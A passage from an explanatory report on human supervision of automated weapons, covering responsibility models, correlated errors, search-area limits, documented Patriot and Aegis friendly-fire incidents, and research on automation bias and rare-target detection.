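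In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much of the final decision comes from the human. They model a weapon that classifies objects and a person who can authorize or abort each attack. The human share is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack an object once its classification is known, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. It is 0 if the person always follows the machine and 1 if the machine's classification has no effect on what the person does. If the same priorities apply to both and the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20%. If the machine is three times as good, the share is close to zero.

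Such a supervisor can still be useful. Someone who overrules the machine once in a thousand reports will have a very small share, even if that one decision saves a busload of people. The result does show that a rational supervisor will usually follow the recommendations of a much better machine. Douer and Meyer also find no difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, but only because their model ignores time.

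### When both make the same mistake

The veto calculations take the supervisor's success rate as given. Douer and Meyer also assume that the person and the machine judge objects by unrelated properties, such as appearance and radio emissions. A supervisor who sees only the munition's video has no independent evidence.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, shows how shared errors arise when one munition checks another. In his example, 60% of false targets are of a type that the sensor mistakes for a real target 5% of the time, 10% are of a type it mistakes 10% of the time, and 30% are of a type it mistakes 20% of the time, for an overall error rate of 10%. An object that one munition has misidentified is more likely to be of the type most often mistaken, so a second munition will also misidentify it 14.5% of the time. Both munitions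 are therefore wrong about 1.45% of false targets, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

The same thing can happen with a human supervisor, and the effect may be larger. Suppose half of the machine's false reports are of vehicles that look just like the target in the video, and the supervisor stops none of these but four in five of the others. False target attacks fall to 21%, not to the 8% expected from her record on the easier cases. Measuring how well her veto works would require testing her on the objects that fool the machine, not on a random selection.

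Shared evidence can also make people too confident. A supervisor who sees the same blurred picture as the machine, but treats its verdict as independent evidence, counts the picture twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that when a person who makes this mistake shares enough evidence with an AI, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Distrusting the AI can partly protect her from this error. The 643 people in the quiz data they analysed gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

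People may not behave this way with weapons, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. For example, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people given AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### People and places missing from the model

In the model, an attack on the real target is a success even if it also kills bystanders. If a launcher is parked beside a clinic, a better sensor makes the munition more likely to hit the launcher and so to kill the people in the clinic. The 32% figure is therefore not the chance of harming civilians, because some false target attacks destroy only decoys and some attacks on the real target kill bystanders.

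Kish and colleagues also assume that false targets are scattered independently of one another, but vehicles gather in car parks, markets and convoys. Suppose half of all search areas contain a town, where 50 false targets are expected, and the other half are empty desert. The average is still 25 false targets per area, and the average chance of attacking one falls to 26%, but that chance is 51% over the towns and zero over the desert. A planner who knows only the average will badly underestimate the danger to people in the towns.

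### Limits on area and duration

These results support proposals for rules that limit how far and how long a weapon may search, but a limit in square kilometres would be crude. Jacques points out that the rate of false target attacks depends on the target and the terrain. It is much lower for a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. At 0.01 false target attacks per square kilometre, his formula gives a munition a 61% chance of searching 50 square kilometres without attacking a false target, if it does not find its target first. At 0.05 the chance is 8%. A limit on the expected number of false targets would follow the risk more closely, but someone would have to estimate that number before each launch.

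Searching a smaller area can reduce false target attacks with little loss of hits. In another case, Kish and colleagues give the planner the target's approximate position, and the munition spirals outwards from there to ten times the typical error (the standard deviation in each direction). It hits the target about 61% of the time. When it misses the target, it keeps searching ground where the target almost certainly isn't, so it attacks a false target in almost all the remaining cases (38.5%). By their formulas, stopping at three times the typical error would remove 91% of the area and lower false target attacks to 32.5%, with almost no loss of hits. Stopping at twice the typical error would lower false target attacks to 25%, but would also lower hits to 57%.

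For a munition that flies at constant speed over new ground, a time limit also limits the area searched. A faster munition would need a shorter limit because it would cover more ground in the same time. A loitering munition may circle over the same few streets for an hour. If nothing below it moved, as Kish and colleagues assume, the later passes would add less risk than the same time over new ground, since the munition would mostly be looking again at objects it had already rejected. But over a busy road, new cars and buses keep arriving, and each one is another chance for a mistake, even though the area has not changed.

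## How have supervised weapons malfunctioned, and what did their operators see?

The best-documented failures of supervised weapons come from air defence, where a machine searches the sky for missiles and aircraft while a crew watches. Governments usually investigate when such a weapon shoots down an airliner or one of their own aircraft, and some publish what they find. There is much less public information about near misses, so the known accidents can show how supervision fails but not how often it does.

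### Dhahran, 1991: the radar that looked in the wrong place

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, but Alpha Battery, the one assigned to the air base, did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a congressional audit, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

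Patriot's radar first processes the signals from its whole beam. When it detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only the signals from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and can attack; otherwise, the system loses it.

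The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make a prediction, the computer converted this count into a number with a fractional part, which its 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. GAO's figures imply an error of about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. The error hardly mattered after an hour, but it grew for as long as the battery ran.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
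|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The times and distances come from GAO. The last column extrapolates to the other times from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, because the missile is then outside the gate. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

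The malfunction thus made the search incomplete. The radar kept scanning, but the computer discarded the signals from the place where the Scud was. A record of the sky scanned would still have looked complete, as would the coverage figure of a drone whose camera had frozen.

GAO does not describe what the crew saw. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a message to an online discussion group, summarizes a magazine interview with a retired officer from the Patriot project. The officer said that the Scud did not appear on the display and that the crew could not attack it even after other units had warned them by voice and data link. This account is second-hand, and the officer blamed the Scud's unusual speed, not the clock, but his description fits the official finding that the system failed to track the missile. If his description is right, the crew could veto the system's targets but could not add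 one it had missed.

The crew's real chance to prevent the disaster came before the Scud was launched. The battery had passed the 20-hour mark at least 80 hours earlier, and at any time since then the crew could have corrected the clock by restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. They did not know they needed to. The Army's Patriot office had received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery that long and never calculated when it would stop working. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

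The Israelis had found the fault because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had the same recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it returned to base, killing both men aboard. The fullest public account of the inquiry is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

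The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. It was actually the second of a pair of Tornado jets, at 17,938 feet, which had just begun its descent. The crew used identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, says the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was misclassified.

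Several safeguards should have prevented this, and all of them failed that night:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile | They covered missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF had lost power. |
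| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes. |
| Checks on the Tornado | Ground staff tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found no fault. The navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly, which could not reveal a power failure. |
| Warning light in the cockpit | Some power failures did not trigger it. |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery. |
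| Approach routes for aircraft | Planners had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. |
| The crew's judgement | The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. |

The inquiry calls the battery's isolation "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was working without its crew. The isolation still mattered. The other Tornado's IFF was working, as The Cove points out, and a crew with the full air picture might have seen that the aircraft they took for a missile was flying in formation with a friendly one.

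The failures gave neither crew any warning. The airmen had a procedure for flying with a broken IFF, but they could not use it without knowing that theirs was broken. The soldiers took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. An IFF query is a search for friendly aircraft, and a search that finds none is only as informative as the equipment at both ends is reliable. If a thousand friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every anti-radiation missile, and one in a hundred has a dead IFF, then ten friendly aircraft will fail to reply for every missile. Only the flight path can then distinguish the aircraft from the missile, and in this case the software's criteria for flight paths were too broad to do so.

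A second interrogation, in Mode 1, might not have helped. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF, the aircraft would not have replied in either mode.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and investigators found that they had followed those rules. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended a live IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

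### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. On 2 April, near Karbala, this precaution failed and a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of both accidents, describes what happened. Radar interference had created a false track, which the display showed as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher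 that became ready would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) gives a different version, based on a newspaper's summary of the military's report. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also plotted it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version the officers fired deliberately, rather than by accident as in Hawley's, but in both they mistook the jet for a missile.

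The second battery's report may have added no information. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, reports that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. If that happened at Karbala, both batteries were wrong for the same reason, like the two munitions in Jacques's example that misidentify the same object.

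An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

A third incident occurred between these two, on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its equipment without hurting anyone. Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements (18%), and Ding, who includes the F-16, counts three in 12 (25%). Both rates are alarming, but neither is a general error rate for Patriot. Many coalition aircraft were flying in 2003 and Iraq fired few missiles, so there were many more chances to hit a friend than an enemy.

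### The *Vincennes*, 1988

In the most lethal of these accidents, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot, had measured the target correctly. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the events from the Pentagon's report and later studies.

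The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared on its radar at 10.47 a.m., after taking off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s captain had watched the jet approach and held his fire, and the Navy had since given its captains more freedom to shoot first. Operators on the *Vincennes* identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter heading for the ship. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire at 10.51, after his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the Aegis display showed it climbing.

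Investigators and researchers have suggested several reasons for this mistake, and they could all be partly right.

- **The track number.** The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474 and a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had labelled it 4131. Aegis automatically settled on 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. This explanation comes from a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, and Ding treats it as possible, not proven.
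- **The numbers on the screen.** The display gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Someone may also have read the distance to the aircraft, which was shrinking, as its altitude.
- **Expectation.** The Navy's investigation blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever does not fit. Later studies put more weight on the quantity of information and the awkward displays.

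The crew of the *Vincennes* also gave too much weight to silence. They sent several warnings and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on those channels. Each unanswered warning after the first therefore added little evidence of hostile intent, as with URSA's spoken warnings to a deaf man.

The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed", because the design left recognizing types of aircraft to human judgement. It also concluded that combat stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors. No Aegis cruiser had been in combat before, so none of the crew had fought with the system.

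### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had ejected moments earlier. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the *Gettysburg* had the latest version of Aegis. The ship's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles like those the Houthis, a rebel group in Yemen, had been firing at the fleet that night.

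The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the attack. The radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.

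The display labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The *Gettysburg*'s crew thought IFF and Link 16 were both working and every friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown object coming towards the fleet looked like an enemy. If they had known their IFF was broken, the label would have been a useful warning.

Both shots came within about a minute. Somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

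Investigators held the *Gettysburg*'s captain mainly responsible. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention IFF or Link 16. It lists as causes a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Yet a Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

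### Patriot and Aegis in use

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode was adapted from software for Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard had little else to hit there, and a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft.

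When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the Gulf War because Scuds came in too fast for a crew to approve each step. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described a control room in Saudi Arabia where two lieutenants and a sergeant watched a screen while the computer issued the command to fire. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode, and in the following years it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

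Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode has few points at which an operator can influence one decision and leave the rest to the machine. Putting the launchers on standby in 2003 was an attempt to improvise such a point. By his account, it failed because the same switch now both prepared the launchers to fire and permitted them to fire, and the tactical director had only the preparation in mind.

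Aegis can also run most of the sequence from tracking to firing by itself, but in both Aegis accidents the ship's captain made the decision to shoot, with a room full of specialists to advise him. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado and the crew accepted the classification, while the *Vincennes*'s crew misidentified an aircraft that Aegis had tracked accurately. Requiring a senior officer to decide would have prevented an accidental launch like the one Hawley describes. It did not save the airliner or the F/A-18 over the Red Sea, because the officer who decided was mistaken about what he was shooting at.

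It is hard to say which practice is safer. Air Force Times counted more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on Navy forces since October 2023, and the *Gettysburg*'s was the only friendly-fire shootdown from that campaign mentioned in the published accounts. This suggests a much lower error rate than Patriot's in 2003, but the Navy was facing many more real missiles, and the count is of attempted attacks rather than engagements.

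After the *Vincennes* accident, the Navy ran a seven-year research programme and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the war never tested the arrangement. The Army also added another check on firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, crews still make mistakes like those of 2003 when tests depart from the script.

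### Trust and training

Hawley blames the two shootdowns of 2003 on uncritical trust and poor preparation. The Army told its crews that Patriot was reliable and drilled them in set procedures, which left them no better than the software at handling unusual cases. He argues that any automated system is fully automatic in practice if its crew has too little training. He had warned of these dangers in a 1992 working paper, and after the shootdowns an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

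The Tornado case is the best evidence for this view, since the British inquiry also found that the Army had taught the crew to trust the system but not to recognize false alarms. The *Gettysburg* case partly fits. Its crew relied on an IFF system that had been failing for weeks, but some of them knew about the faults and did not report them properly.

The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe Aegis, so greater suspicion of it would not have saved Flight 655. They lacked a quick way to check their belief against the altitude on the display. At Dhahran, a crew who understood the software deeply might have restarted it every few hours. But that would have been a lot to expect of a battery crew, since the Army's own experts had not calculated when the software would fail.

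Hawley recommends that crews practise on difficult cases and learn through experience when to trust the system, but he doubts that training can solve the problem and writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory experiments also show that people are bad at watching for rare events.

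### The way the military buys software

Ding looks for the causes of accidents in how the software was developed years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials settle the requirements first, a contractor writes the program, and its users try it only at the end, when basic changes cost too much. Ding argues that this method leads to accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, designers fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and faults that testers find go uncorrected.

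Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. In the 1970s he argued for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it, but RCA left it out. The designers of the Patriot used at Dhahran expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Before 2003, testers found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. A Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that Patriot's problems with identification friend or foe (IFF), which had shown up in exercises, had never been properly fixed.

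Ding also gives a reason to be wary of official inquiries. Military officers usually write them, and they tend to examine the crew. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* names Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

Ding's theory explains less about the other failures. The Tornado's failed IFF, the missing codes and the communications equipment delayed in transit had little to do with how the Army bought Patriot's software. At Dhahran, the developers corrected the clock within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and they modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. The remaining causes were the slow transport of the correction and a vague warning. Ding says the Army did not give the correction priority, but GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

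The comparison is also flawed, because if the Pentagon bought nearly all its software by the waterfall method, nearly all its accidents would involve waterfall software, whatever caused them. Ding's contrasting case is a program that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users, and when it began to fail under the load, they repaired it within 12 hours. This was a success, but a scheduling program does not have to distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile within a minute. A stronger test would compare two air defence systems that differed mainly in development method.

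### Whether the operators were really in control

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, argue that automation has made human control "meaningless" in some decisions to fire. They say machines have taken over more of the work, leaving operators with tasks that are small but "impossibly complex", and that operators take the blame when something goes wrong. In their view, real control requires that the operator understand how the system picks its targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its conclusions.

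Some of these conditions were missing in several cases. The tactical director in Hawley's account did not understand, or forgot, what his order would make the system do. The Tornado's attackers could not see the wider air picture and had a minute to question a machine they had learned to trust. Alpha Battery had no target to question. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. In press reports, the suspected cause was at first the gun's computer and later a mechanical fault. Because the cause is unsettled, the accident is not evidence for or against the argument.

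Bode and Watts also discuss two airliners shot down by crews that seem to have been isolated. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the launch vehicle was probably working without the rest of its battery. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor, a short-range system mounted on a vehicle. An Iranian commander said that the operator had tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. It is unclear how much can be learned about automation from either case. Bode and Watts do not know which mode the Buk was in, and they think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, which flies very differently. If so, the operator had full control of the weapon but knew too little to use it well.

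Bode and Watts chose cases in which operators failed, so their cases cannot show how often operators have stopped a wrong attack. One comparison in their account suggests that supervision can work. The captain of the *Sides* had the same radar data and the same few minutes as the *Vincennes*, but he did not fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". His ship did not have Aegis and was not in the gunfight, and he had more attention to spare for what the aircraft was doing.

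## Can a person watching a system notice that it has missed something or failed?

The captain of the *Sides* could judge the airliner for himself because it was on his screen. A person supervising a searching machine can check a wrong report in the same way, but when the machine overlooks somebody, there is no report for her to check.

If the drone in the commander's building reports an armed man in the kitchen, she can open the picture, see that he is holding a broom and reject the report within seconds. If the drone flies for 20 minutes and reports nobody, she has to watch all of the video to find people the software overlooked, and the video won't show anyone in a bedroom the drone never entered. To notice that the drone missed the bedroom, she has to compare its route with a plan of the building, if she has one.

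Ten reports take about as long to check whether they come from one building or a whole town, but checking for people the drone missed takes more work in the town because there are more places to look.

When a system's search is incomplete, the supervisor usually gets no report of what it missed. A malfunction can cause either a missing report or a false one. Patriot's software misidentified a Tornado aircraft as a missile in 2003, and at Dhahran it failed to track a real missile. Automation bias covers both what psychologists call errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

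### Machines that work steadily

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the alternating one.

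High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the steady routines were unreliable. People seem to check a machine less once its behaviour stops changing, however reliable it is.

People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine was steady. This is some of the best evidence that supervision can work. It also suggests that a supervisor should have no other task, though in practice she may have to answer a radio, keep a log and watch several drones.

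The sessions were short compared with a military watch. People tend to get worse at detecting rare events as a watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people monitoring an automatic system that failed only once in a session. Those who also had other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late.

### Waiting for the prompt

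*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automatic aid with people who did the same work without one. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges. In a little over an hour, 100 events needed a response.

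Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could make both mistakes, and had told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. (The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.)

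| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 at which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

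The students handled missing reports better than wrong ones, which seems to contradict the idea that missing reports are harder to catch. But they had only a map and four gauges to watch, all in view and all accurate. A supervisor whose drone has searched a whole district has far more to check, and some of it may not be on her screen. The experiment does show that people often accept a wrong report even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

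In the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. They gained about 11 where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. The abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true only of the events the aid got wrong, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the result should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The aid would have done more harm than good overall only if a mistake made when it was wrong was at least 1.8 times as harmful as one made when it was right. For a commander deciding whether to strike a building, missing a family could easily be that much worse than a false alarm.

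The scoring makes the exact ratio doubtful. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one, while only the correct response counted for the 88 ordinary events. This may partly explain why students without the aid did so well on the unannounced events.

On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They knew it was fallible and still waited for it to prompt them. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

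Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The co-pilots had to help watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, and the pairs missed as many unannounced events as the students who worked alone. Explaining both kinds of error to the students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. An instruction can prompt a warned student to check the instruments, but she has no such prompt when the system fails to announce an event.

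### Things that are seldom there

If the supervisor does watch all the video herself, she is searching for something she will seldom find, and people are bad at that even without a machine to rely on.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the rare-target or low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with simulated X-rays of baggage. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, searchers missed four times as large a share of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this differs from the usual test of vigilance, in which the signal appears only briefly. An X-ray stays in view until the searcher moves on, so she can miss the target even with as much time as she wants.

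People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. In a baggage-screening game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

One reason is that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to eye-movement studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A person checking a system's incomplete search can therefore search incompletely too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions habit as another reason, since people who have answered "nothing there" many times begin to give that answer too quickly.

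People also demand more evidence before they say that a target is there. Psychologists distinguish this threshold, the criterion, from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from other things. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A searcher who finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of the other images has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. If she raises her threshold until she finds only 60% of targets, the same d′ means that her false alarms fall to 1%. Her eyesight and skill have not changed, but she now misses four times as many targets.

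Raising the threshold makes sense when every error is equally serious. In 1,000 images with ten targets, the eager searcher makes about 100 errors, 99 of them false alarms, while the cautious one makes about 14, four of them misses. But raising the threshold is a poor policy when a false alarm causes a minute's delay and a miss may kill a family.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large rise (1.8 standard deviations) in the threshold when targets were rare, and no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished and that the true effect may be smaller.

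They also found that the effect was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Most of these messages confirm that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. Laboratory experiments that give constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for supervisors, who seldom learn so quickly whether they were right. But some supervisors do get such feedback. If soldiers enter every building that the drone has reported empty and nearly always find it empty, the supervisor may also learn to expect nothing.

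Not every experiment has found the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. When the effect occurs, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not help.

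Most of this research concerns finding objects in pictures, but a supervisor is also looking for failures of the machine, such as a frozen camera or a gap in its route. No experiment described here measured how often people miss such failures as they become rarer. The explanations for the rare-target effect seem to apply, since someone who has found the route map complete 500 times has reason to check it less carefully the next time.

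### The price of a reliable machine

The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its supervisor gets at noticing failures. If she oversees five searches a day and the machine fails in one search out of ten, she will encounter a failure about every other day. If it fails in one out of 10,000, she will encounter one about every five and a half years, and may well finish her posting without seeing any.

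She also learns nothing from the silent failures she misses, so the more she misses, the more reliable the machine will seem to her. If it fails in ten searches out of 1,000 and she catches six of the failures, her experience will suggest that it fails six times in 1,000.

Experiments give this some support. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reports that people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. This agrees with the 1993 results, though again the steadiness of the machines' accuracy could be as much the cause as its level.

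A more reliable machine can be safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose a poor machine fails in 500 of 1,000 searches and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, leaving 50 uncaught. A much better machine fails in only ten, but its supervisor has grown used to success and misses 40% of them, leaving four uncaught. The commander should still prefer the better machine, but he would be wrong to assume that its supervisor also catches 90% of failures. That assumption would lead him to expect one uncaught failure instead of four.

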